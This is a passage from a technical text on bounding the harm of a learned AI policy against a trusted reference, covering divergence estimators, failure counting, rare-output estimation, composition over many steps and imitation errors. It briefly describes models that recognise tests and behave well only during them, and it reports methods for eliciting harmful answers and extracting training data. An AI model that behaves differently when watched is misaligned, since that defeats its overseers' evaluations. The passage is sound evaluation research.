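For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the log ratio needs about 4,000 draws and the corrected version needs about 210. The squared version overstates the divergence by a fifth here, and by much more when the policies are far apart. If the learned policy always gives one response that the reference gives with probability e^(−10), the divergence is 10 nats, but the squared version estimates 50 nats.

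The correction can make the estimate worse when the learned policy almost never does something the reference does. Suppose the learned pharmacist gives the branded drug once in a million prescriptions, while the reference gives it 10% of the time. The true divergence is about 0.105 nats, but each generic package contributes only 0.005. The rest comes from the one package in a million that is branded, where Q/P is 100,000. A sample of ordinary size will probably miss that package and make the policies look 20 times closer than they are.

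Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found this problem in practice in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They compared GPT-2, an early language model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, using 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts. The fine-tuned model rarely wrote the negative reviews that had been common before, and when it did, Q/P was very large. For some prompts the variance can be unbounded.

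Amini et al. recommend a per-token estimator. The developer samples a text from P as before, computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adds up these values. This replaces the log ratio of each sampled token with its average over all the tokens P could have chosen, a technique called Rao–Blackwellization. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, and Amini et al. prove that its variance is at most that of the plain estimator. It adds little computation because a language model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The table gives estimates in nats, averaged over prompts, with standard deviations.

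| Estimator | 1 draw per prompt | 10 draws per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Log ratio with correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Log ratio with correction, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Per token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Amini and colleagues attribute the low average in the second row to numerical instability. In the third row, the developer multiplies the correction by a weight chosen from a pilot sample to minimise the variance. This removes the instability but gains almost nothing over the plain log ratio. The per-token version needs about half as many draws as the plain log ratio for the same precision.

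All of these estimators require outputs from the learned policy. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation of the corrected version, scoring tokens from any other source still gives a non-negative number, but that number no longer estimates either KL divergence. Developers can easily make this mistake by scoring human-written answers or outputs saved from an earlier checkpoint. They can still use the saved outputs if they multiply each term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the earlier checkpoint's.

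No inequality like Hoeffding's covers KL divergence in general, because a single log ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the learned policy does something the reference never does, even once in a million draws, the KL divergence is infinite, but 100,000 draws will miss this behaviour 90% of the time and give a small estimate. The same behaviour adds only one in a million to the total variation distance. A confidence interval for KL therefore requires an assumption about how large the log ratio can get.

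### Why no sample bounds the max-divergence

The largest ratio may occur at an output that the developer has never drawn. Suppose the learned policy matches the reference except on two outputs. The reference gives the first with probability 10⁻⁸ and the second with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while the learned policy never gives the first and gives the second with probability 10⁻⁸. A million draws from the learned policy miss the second output 99% of the time. Every ratio in the sample is then exactly 1, as it would be if the policies were identical, but the max-divergence is ln 10⁹² ≈ 212 nats.

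The numbers 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are arbitrary, because for any sample size and any claimed limit, some pair of policies exceeds the limit and still passes the test 99% of the time. With a language model, the developer can check the whole vocabulary at every position of a sampled text, which will reveal a dangerous token at any of those positions even if it wasn't sampled. But a dangerous continuation may begin only after several unlikely tokens, so this check can miss it. The largest ratio found is therefore only a lower limit on the max-divergence.

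### Counting failures

Sometimes the developer can draw outputs from two policies but can't compute the probabilities of either, for example when one is a human demonstrator. Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues note that estimating divergences of this kind from samples alone is provably hard without strong assumptions. Suppose each policy chooses evenly among 10⁴⁷ texts. A million draws from each will almost certainly contain no text twice, whether the policies choose from the same texts (distance 0) or from completely different ones (distance 1). Without knowing how the texts are related, nobody can tell the two cases apart.

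A developer who has no benign policy can still count failures. On any input, the distance from the learned policy to the nearest benign behaviour equals the learned policy's probability of harm, by the same argument as for whole policies. The failure rate therefore estimates the average of that distance.

Suppose the policy fails with probability p on each trial, and n independent trials produce no failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). It falls to 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Any policy with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have failed at least once with a probability of more than 95%, so

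p ≤ 3/n at 95% confidence.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is 0.03%, or one failure in about 3,300, after 10,000 trials, and one in a million after 3 million trials. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n. A single failure raises the 95% limit to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The 95% is how often the test would catch a single bad policy. A bad policy is more likely to get through if the developer keeps testing new versions until one passes. Out of 20 versions that each fail at a rate of 3/n, at least one will have a clean record 64% of the time. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow each version a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which doubles the limit on the failure rate to 6/n.

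The rule depends on three assumptions.

- **The inputs match deployment.** The trials must be independent draws from the inputs that the policy will receive, since an average says little about rare inputs that an attacker might pick. Drawing 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 trials, but if failures depend only on the prompt, the limit is 3%, not 0.03%.
- **The judge recognises failures.** If it catches 80% of them, whatever their kind, the limit rises to 3.75/n. If it always misses one kind, a clean record provides no limit on that kind.
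- **The policy behaves the same when tested.** A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them can pass any number of trials.

On the third assumption, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model could meet in deployment. The failure rate on that distribution would be positive but far too small to estimate by counting failures in samples, so this requires one of the rare-event methods below.

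The 3/n rule also provides a substitute for a bound on max-divergence when both policies' probabilities are available. Let k be the largest log ratio among n outputs of the learned policy. With 95% confidence, at most 3/n of its outputs have a higher one, so, averaged over inputs,

P(unsafe event) ≤ e^k Q(unsafe event) + 3/n.

This bound has the same form as Vyas and colleagues' bound for copyright, with 3/n in place of δ, the probability of an extreme log ratio. If k is 1 nat, n is 3 million draws and the reference does harm once in a million times, the bound on the learned policy's probability of harm is 3.7 in a million. The test uses a trusted figure for the reference's risk instead of judging samples for harm.

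### Testing the inputs most likely to fail

Trials in the physical world are expensive. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. By the 3/n rule, the carmaker would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that its car crashes at most once per 100 million miles on average.

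Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing risky inputs more often than they occur and correcting for the difference. Suppose a policy fails only on one unusual type of prescription, which makes up one input in 1,000, and fails on 1% of those. Random testing takes 10 million trials to produce 100 failures. Testing only the unusual type takes 10,000, and dividing the 1% by 1,000 gives the overall rate of one in 100,000. In general, the tester multiplies each failure on input x by D(x)/T(x), where D is the true distribution of inputs and T is the test distribution. The average over all trials is then correct, as long as T gives some probability to every input on which the policy can fail.

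Choosing T requires some idea of where failures lie, but a good policy provides few examples. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a neural network on it to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions at random and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability. To estimate the failure rate, the tester accepts each random start with a probability equal to the square root of its prediction, and weights the failures to correct for this selection. Using the square root minimises the variance of the estimate if the predictions are right.

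The experiments used simulated agents that drove a car around a track or kept a humanoid body standing. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training it took at most 300,000 episodes, and it would have a 6.5% chance of getting through that many random episodes without a fall. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95% confidence.

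| Task | Finding a failure: random | Finding a failure: guided | Estimating the rate: random | Estimating the rate: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If training has introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may give it a very low score. The tester then seldom tries the inputs that cause it, so the estimate is usually too low. Occasionally the tester does sample one of these failures, and its huge weight makes the estimate far too high. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the method and using the random-testing result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against wasted effort, but it can't reveal a new kind of failure that is too rare for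 random testing to find.

### Rare outputs on a single prompt

Importance sampling can also be applied to a language model's outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why a single answer per prompt is a poor test. They gave several models 313 harmful requests, once with the model always choosing its most likely token and then 10,000 times with random sampling.

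| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled in the single answer | Fulfilled at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer as harmful for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

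To estimate such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations (the numbers its layers compute) to make refusals less likely. They then brought this version closer to the original, for example by letting it write only the first few tokens of an answer. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

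The estimates also changed greatly with wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings, none meant as an attack. Direct sampling can easily check the high estimates but not the lowest, since 10,000 samples can't confirm a rate of one in eight million. The comparison with direct sampling also left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer. If the original model can produce a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces, the estimate will probably miss it.

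### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling still requires finding examples of the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A planted trigger poses the same problem. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for estimates that don't depend on finding a failure.

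Their main method uses the activations just before a model chooses its next token:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Split each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of artificial records for which the model would output the target token.

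Suppose the target appears only when both parts of an input are unusual in a particular way, and each part is unusual in that way in one input out of 10,000. If the parts are independent, the true rate is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains six or seven examples of each unusual part but almost certainly none of both together, and recombining the parts across inputs gives roughly the right rate. The estimate is too low if the unusual parts tend to occur together and too high if they tend to exclude each other.

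The test used transformer language models with only one, two or four layers, and eight artificial input distributions with independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton measured each token's true rate from 4.3 billion samples and chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. The recombination method did better than random sampling, but two importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs did better still.

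That ranking depends on an adjustment that would be impossible in real use, where nobody would know the true rates. Many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to those rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the unadjusted estimates with a rule that accepts zeros. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no suitable input. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

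Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The copies follow a probability distribution fitted to real activations. The resulting estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more from token to token. When the scoring rule penalised over- and underestimates about equally, the new method scored better than recombination on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When the rule penalised underestimates heavily, recombination scored better. The second rule seems more appropriate for a catastrophic harm, since an overestimate leads to extra testing, while an underestimate may lead someone to release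 a dangerous model.

Neither method has been shown to work on a large model or for a failure that takes more than one token. Activations reached in stages may also be ones that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds". They also mention a 2026 paper by Hilton, Christiano and others, whose method estimates the probability of rare events without running the network on any samples. It can be more accurate than sampling, but so far only for wide networks with random, untrained weights.

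### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the worst queries in a small test to predict how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest values and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries. The linear relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

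On such a line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of e^(−10), or 0.005%, and the worst of 1,000 has e^(−5), or 0.7%. The factor is one half, so the worst of 10,000 queries is forecast to have a probability of e^(−2.5), or 8%, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 29%. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failure.

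Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, looked for a telling keyword, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

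The largest deployment in these tests was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, and both sets came from the same distribution. Estimating elicitation probabilities by direct sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling. Angell and colleagues later used this method and predicted the worst of 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%. Their predictions were accurate, but they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups, which made the task easier than predicting the response to new requests.

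Ten points from a small test may also come from the wrong part of the distribution. If a policy is dangerous only on prescriptions with a one-in-a-million misprint, the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary prescriptions all have tiny elicitation probabilities, and extending the line through them gives another tiny estimate. Extrapolation can predict a failure that grows gradually more likely across the test queries, but not one with a separate cause that is absent from the test.

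## Adding up the bound over many inputs

A policy that is very unlikely to fail on one input may still be likely to fail over a year of use. How fast the risk grows depends on what changes from one input to the next. In the earlier agency example, one pharmacist in 100 poisons every customer and the others poison nobody. If one pharmacist fills 100 prescriptions, the probability that somebody dies is 1%. If the agency sends a new pharmacist for each prescription, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

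### One draw or many

A bound on whole policies doesn't grow as the policy handles more inputs. After training, behaviour depends only on the policy, the inputs and later random choices, so by the data-processing inequality, running the policy can't increase the distance that existed when training ended. If a distribution over policies is within ε of a benign one, the distribution over histories it produces is also within ε of the one the benign distribution would produce, however long the histories are.

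The bound grows with each new policy the developer draws. A developer who replaces a model every month with a newly trained one draws 12 policies a year. At ε = 1%, the probability that at least one of them is not benign can reach 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

A bound on single inputs gives less protection over a series. In the earlier example, each pharmacist gave a lethal dose for one of 100 possible prescriptions, so a 1% risk per prescription became a certainty over all 100. A 1% risk per input can mean a total risk of 1%, 63% or 100% over 100 inputs.

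If a benign policy may have a small probability of harm τ on each input, both kinds of growth appear in one formula. For a policy drawn once and used T times,

P(any harm) ≤ ε + Tτ.

With ε at 1% and τ at one in a million, the limit is 1.01% after 100 inputs and 2% after 10,000. After a million inputs it exceeds 100%, and nearly all of that comes from τ.

### The rules for T steps

Suppose the learned policy P and the reference Q each go through T steps. At each step a policy receives an input, which may depend on everything before it, and gives an output. The source of the inputs follows the same rule for both policies, so its probabilities cancel when we divide the probability of a history under P by its probability under Q:

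ln[P(history)/Q(history)] = Σ ln[P(yₜ | hₜ)/Q(yₜ | hₜ)].

Here yₜ is the output at step t, and hₜ is everything before it, including the current input. Log ratios therefore add up along a history. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, uses a similar factorisation to prove the simplest composition rule in data privacy, which covers analyses that run independently of one another.

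The table gives the rules, with an example of 100 steps at a distance of 0.01 each.

| Measure | Limit over T steps | Where the limit ε per step must hold | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is at most Tε | Every history | 0.63 |
| KL(learned‖reference) | Tε | On average over the learned policy's histories | 1 nat |
| Order-2 Rényi | Tε | Every history | 1 nat |
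| Max-divergence | Tε | Every history | 1 nat |

The rule for total variation distance follows from coupling the two policies step by step. While their histories agree, both policies face the same input, and a coupling can make their next outputs agree with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore still agree after T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the distance between their histories is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is only an average over histories, the weaker bound Tε still holds, whichever policy generates those histories.

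For KL(learned||reference), the sum is exact if the analyst averages each step's divergence over the learned policy's histories. Using the reference's histories can give a very different result. Suppose the learned pharmacist opens half of her conversations with a question that the reference asks once in 100. After the question, she always recommends a drug that the reference recommends once in 1,000, so the divergence at that step is 6.9 nats. This step adds 3.5 nats to the true total, but averaging over the reference's conversations would add only 0.07.

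These rules limit the distance between whole histories, which isn't always necessary. If the harm is a single output, and the reference's risk is at most q after every possible history, the analyst can apply the event bound at each step and add up the risks. With a max-divergence of 0.01 per step and q at one in a billion, the total risk over 10,000 steps is at most 10,000 × e^0.01 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 100,000.

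Two situations require a distance between histories. The first is when the harm lies in a pattern, such as 10,000 individually reasonable prescriptions that together supply a drug ring. The second is when the reference is risky after some unusual histories and the learned policy reaches those histories more often than the reference does.

### Adding KL before converting it

A developer who has a KL divergence for each step can get a tighter bound on the overall total variation distance by adding the KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats at each of 100 steps. Adding these gives 0.02 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation distance of at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step first gives at most √(0.0002/2) = 0.01 per step, and adding 100 of these gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative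 because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

Coin tosses show why the second calculation is much better. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01 from a fair coin in total variation distance and 0.0002 nats from it in KL divergence. In 100 tosses, the biased coin lands heads 51 times on average and the fair coin 50, but chance typically moves either count by about 5. The two sequences are therefore hard to tell apart, and the total variation distance between them is only about 0.08. The difference in expected heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the typical chance variation grows only with its square root. The bound from Pinsker's inequality therefore takes about 10,000 tosses to reach 1, while the sum of the per-toss total variation distances reaches 1 after 100.

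For a rare harm, the developer should apply the two-bin calculation to the total KL instead of using total variation distance. Suppose the reference causes harm once in a million steps, and so in at most one in 10,000 series of 100 steps. If the total KL over a series is 0.02 nats, the two-bin calculation bounds the learned policy's risk at 0.63% per series, while total variation distance gives a bound of about 10%.

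The gain disappears when the learned policy differs from the reference by giving outputs that the reference never gives. A pharmacist who gives a lethal dose with probability 1% at each step is only 0.01 from a benign colleague in total variation distance, but KL(learned||reference) is infinite. The differences at each step don't cancel out over 100 steps, so the probability of at least one death is 63%.

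KL divergences add up across tokens, so a tiny divergence per token can become a large one over a long conversation, as the earlier experiment with an imitated teacher showed.

### Advanced composition

Max-divergence also grows more slowly than its simple rule implies if the analyst accepts a small probability of an exception. This result comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. An analysis is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε, up or down. Organisations usually run many analyses on the same data, so researchers have studied how these factors accumulate.

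Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give a formula by Dwork and colleagues that is now known as advanced composition. If each of T steps has a max-divergence of at most ε in both directions, then for any event

P(event) ≤ e^E Q(event) + δ, with E = Tε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2T ln(1/δ)).

For ε = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, plain addition gives a bound of 100 nats. With δ at one in a million, advanced composition gives E = 1.005 + 5.257 ≈ 6.3 nats. If the reference policy supplies the drug ring with probability one in a billion over the 10,000 prescriptions, a factor of e¹⁰⁰ gives no protection. Multiplying that probability by e^E, about 520, and adding δ keeps the learned policy's probability below 1.6 in a million, with most of that bound coming from δ.

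The first term of E bounds the total KL divergence. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) restates the lemma behind it, that the KL divergence is at most ε(e^ε − 1) if the max-divergence is at most ε in both directions. This bound is about ε², or 0.0001 nats here, which is a hundredth of the largest possible log ratio. The KL divergence is so small because it is an average of log ratios, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

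The second term accounts for the chance that the sum exceeds its average. Each log ratio lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so over 10,000 steps their sum varies by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 nat. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for steps that depend on earlier ones, shows that the sum exceeds its average by more than 5.257 nats with probability at most one in a million. The sum would reach 100 nats only if every step had the largest possible ratio. In Steinke's example, where an analyst adds random noise to each published figure, this requires every noise term to be positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵀ.

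Kairouz and colleagues also derived the exact limit, which is about 4.9 nats for these numbers. According to *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), a separate limit on total variation distance tightens this further. A max-divergence of 0.01 in both directions allows a total variation distance of up to 0.005 per step. If the developer knows that the distance is at most 0.001, the limit falls from about 4.9 nats to about 2. If each step has its own probability of an exception, those probabilities add up in full, so 10,000 steps with a one-in-a-million probability each contribute 1% in total.

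### Why the bound must hold in both directions

The definition of differential privacy bounds the ratio of output probabilities in both directions, because adding a person to one dataset is the same as removing them from another. A learned policy and its reference can't be swapped in this way. Advanced composition needs both bounds, so a developer can't use it after showing only that the learned policy never makes any output much more likely than the reference does.

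Suppose a careful pharmacist, the reference, calls the doctor on 1% of prescriptions, seemingly at random, and the learned pharmacist never calls but otherwise behaves identically. Each of the learned pharmacist's outputs is 1/0.99 times as likely as under the reference, so the max-divergence from the learned side is 0.01005 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the reference makes calls the learned pharmacist never makes. No log ratio is negative, so nothing cancels, and after 10,000 prescriptions the total is 100.5 nats on every history. The probability that the careful pharmacist makes no calls over that many prescriptions is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The missing calls matter if they are how doctors learn of their own mistakes.

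This affects the sampling methods that cap the ratio by construction. A 1% quantilizer discards 99% of the reference's outputs, so the log ratio of each output it keeps is ln 100. Using it at three steps can make a harmful pattern 100³, or a million, times as likely as under the reference. Best-of-4 sampling can reach a similar factor after ten steps, since 4¹⁰ is about 1.05 million. A system can avoid this growth by generating several complete conversations and choosing once among them, because the cap of 100 or 4 then covers the whole conversation. But this isn't possible when a real person has to reply between steps.

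### Compounding errors in imitation

A policy's outputs often affect its later inputs. A pharmacist who puts two drugs in the wrong drawers will later reach into those drawers. If she was trained on records of a demonstrator who kept the drawers in order, the records don't show what to do when drugs are misplaced.

Suppose an imitator errs on a fraction ε of steps in the situations the demonstrator encountered, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that over T steps, the imitator's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. If errors had no lasting effect, the excess would be at most Tε.

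The drawer example shows how the worst case arises. Suppose the learned pharmacist mixes up the drawers at the first prescription of the day with probability 1%, and makes no other mistakes while they are in order. On the demonstrator's histories, where the drawers are in order before every prescription, her average error rate over 100 prescriptions is 0.01%, which adds up to 0.01 wrong packages a day. When she works on her own, a mix-up at the first prescription makes all 100 packages wrong, so the expected number is 1% × 100 = 1. This equals T²ε, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01%.

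Small errors can also compound when no single one is decisive. Suppose a patient should receive two drugs in alternation, and a learned policy dispenses them by checking which drug it gave last and handing over the other. If it mistakenly repeats the last drug 1% of the time, each slip reverses the order until the next slip. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for this kind of prediction that gives about 29 wrong packages in 100.

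Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training examples from the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's record.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the situations it encounters.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to all earlier examples, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

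If a policy errs on a share ε of steps in its own histories, its excess cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. She would notice the mixed-up drawers and fix them, so u is about 1, and with an error rate of 0.01% the excess cost is at most 0.01 packages a day. DAgger's guarantee adds a constant that doesn't grow with T, and in such a small example that constant could be larger than 0.01.

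For safety, the bound is weakest when a mistake is irreversible, because the demonstrator can't repair it. Then u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. The method also requires a partly trained policy to act and make mistakes. Ross and colleagues reduce the number of mistakes by letting the demonstrator choose some of the actions in early rounds. Where a single mistake could kill someone, the learner would have to practise in a simulation.

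### The probability of any deviation

The probability that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator is at most Tε, even if the analyst measured ε only on the demonstrator's histories. Until the first departure, the imitator's history is one that the demonstrator could have produced, so the measured error rate still applies. If ε is 0.01% and there are 100 steps, the probability of any departure is at most 1%. The bound on total cost has a factor of T² instead of T because a departure can raise the cost at all T steps.

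Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, express this in one inequality:

loss in total reward ≤ R × P(any deviation),

where R is the range of the total reward over a whole history. If every step can lose one point, R is T and the limit is T²ε. If the only question is whether a catastrophe happens, the total loss is either 0 or 1, so R is 1 and the limit is Tε. A developer who wants to bound the probability of a catastrophe therefore faces linear growth. Quadratic growth matters for costs that continue to build up after a mistake.

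Foster and colleagues also revised the standard view of how many demonstrations an imitator needs. Earlier analyses estimated an average error per step and then multiplied it by T. It is better to ask how often a candidate policy would deviate anywhere in a history. Suppose the demonstrator and all N candidates are deterministic, meaning that each always gives the same output in the same situation. A candidate that deviates in a share ρ of histories agrees with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, however long the histories are. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations therefore has

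ρ ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

Their theorem extends this to candidates that act partly at random, trained with ordinary log loss. It limits the lost reward to 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. For e¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a million demonstrations and δ at 1%, the limit is about 0.8% of R, whether a history has ten steps or 10,000. The older analysis gives a limit T times larger, ignoring constants.

The result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, that her actions are deterministic, and that the same policy, such as one neural network, handles every step. If each step has its own separate policy, ln N grows with T, and quadratic growth returns when every step can carry a cost. If the demonstrator varies her choices, the number of demonstrations may also need to grow with T² when every step can carry a cost, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in the worst case.

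They also prove that, under the same assumptions, DAgger can't improve on plain imitation in general. It can still need fewer demonstrations in particular cases, for example when each step has a separate policy and the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss, adjusted for the range of the reward, didn't grow with the number of steps. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

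When actions are continuous, as with a robot arm, an imitator will never follow a demonstrator's path exactly, so the probability of some deviation is 1. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, by Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, therefore bounds the probability that the two paths ever differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The bound relies on simple controllers that pull the robot back toward the intended path, so that small errors shrink instead of growing. In a simulated drone task, an imitator with such controllers and some added noise did better after one demonstration than an imitator with neither did after ten. The guarantee weakens quickly as the tolerance shrinks, so it is most useful where small deviations are harmless.

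### Inputs chosen by a user who sees earlier answers

The composition rules still apply when a user reads each answer before deciding what to ask next, because how the user chooses questions is part of the source of the inputs and cancels in the log ratio. Kairouz and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses every query after seeing all earlier results. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) shows that the best possible bound is the same for queries chosen this way as for queries fixed in advance.

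This holds only if the per-step limit covers every input the user might choose. If the limit is an average over typical inputs, the user can choose inputs where the distance is large, and earlier answers may help the user find them.

Even when the limit holds on each input, the total over many inputs can be large. For example, near access-freeness limits the log ratio to k bits on each prompt, but Aloni Cohen proved that a user can sometimes still extract the training data word for word over many prompts, however small k is.

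In his proof, the reference ignores its training data and answers every prompt with a random bit, 0 or 1. The model he constructs treats the prompt as a position in the training data and gives the bit stored there slightly more often than chance. At k = 0.1, the bound allows it to give the correct bit 53.6% of the time. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but a user who repeats the prompt 5,300 times and takes the majority answer is almost certain to get that bit right. A poem of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits, so the user could recover all of it with about 42 million prompts and a more than 99% chance of success. If k is 8, the model can return a whole character at a time, so 1,000 prompts are enough.

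Each answer stays within the limit, but over 5,300 prompts the permitted log ratio adds up to 530 bits, far more than anyone needs to learn a single bit. No individual answer contains the harm, because the user assembles the poem. A filter that compared each answer with the poem would therefore block nothing.

The construction proves that the definition isn't sufficient, but it doesn't show that ordinary models leak in this way. Cohen also discusses an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeated a prompt to image-generating models and kept the output most similar to a protected picture. This raised the rate of copying from 0.40% to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the same method raised it from 8.52% to 77.36%. Their system differed from the one Vyas and colleagues analysed, so Cohen considers this strong evidence of a weakness but not a direct test of the theorem.

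A bound on whole policies would prevent this accumulation. If the training process is ε-differentially private, removing one work from the data changes the probability that training produces a model in any given set by a factor of at most e^ε. Everything a user does with the model happens after training, so the factor is the same for one prompt or 42 million. At ε = 5, a user is at most about 148 times as likely to get a copy of the work as with a model trained without it.

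Cohen uses this fact to give a guarantee to users who take care not to copy. The guarantee requires that no protected work, or anything derived from it, appears in more than one training item. He calls this hopeless for enormous pretraining datasets, but thinks it is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items. The risks for different works also add up, so the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows.

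### A budget for one year

Heavy use can turn a tiny failure rate per input into thousands of failures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 940 billion a year at that rate. Use has probably grown since then, and the figures below would grow in proportion.

Suppose the reference gives a seriously harmful answer once in a billion messages. The table shows how many such answers a learned policy could give in a year under three limits.

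| Limit on the distance per message | Harmful answers per message, at most | Expected harmful answers in a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.000001 | 1.0 in a million | 940,000 |
| KL(learned‖reference) of 0.000001 nats | 0.23 in a million | 210,000 |
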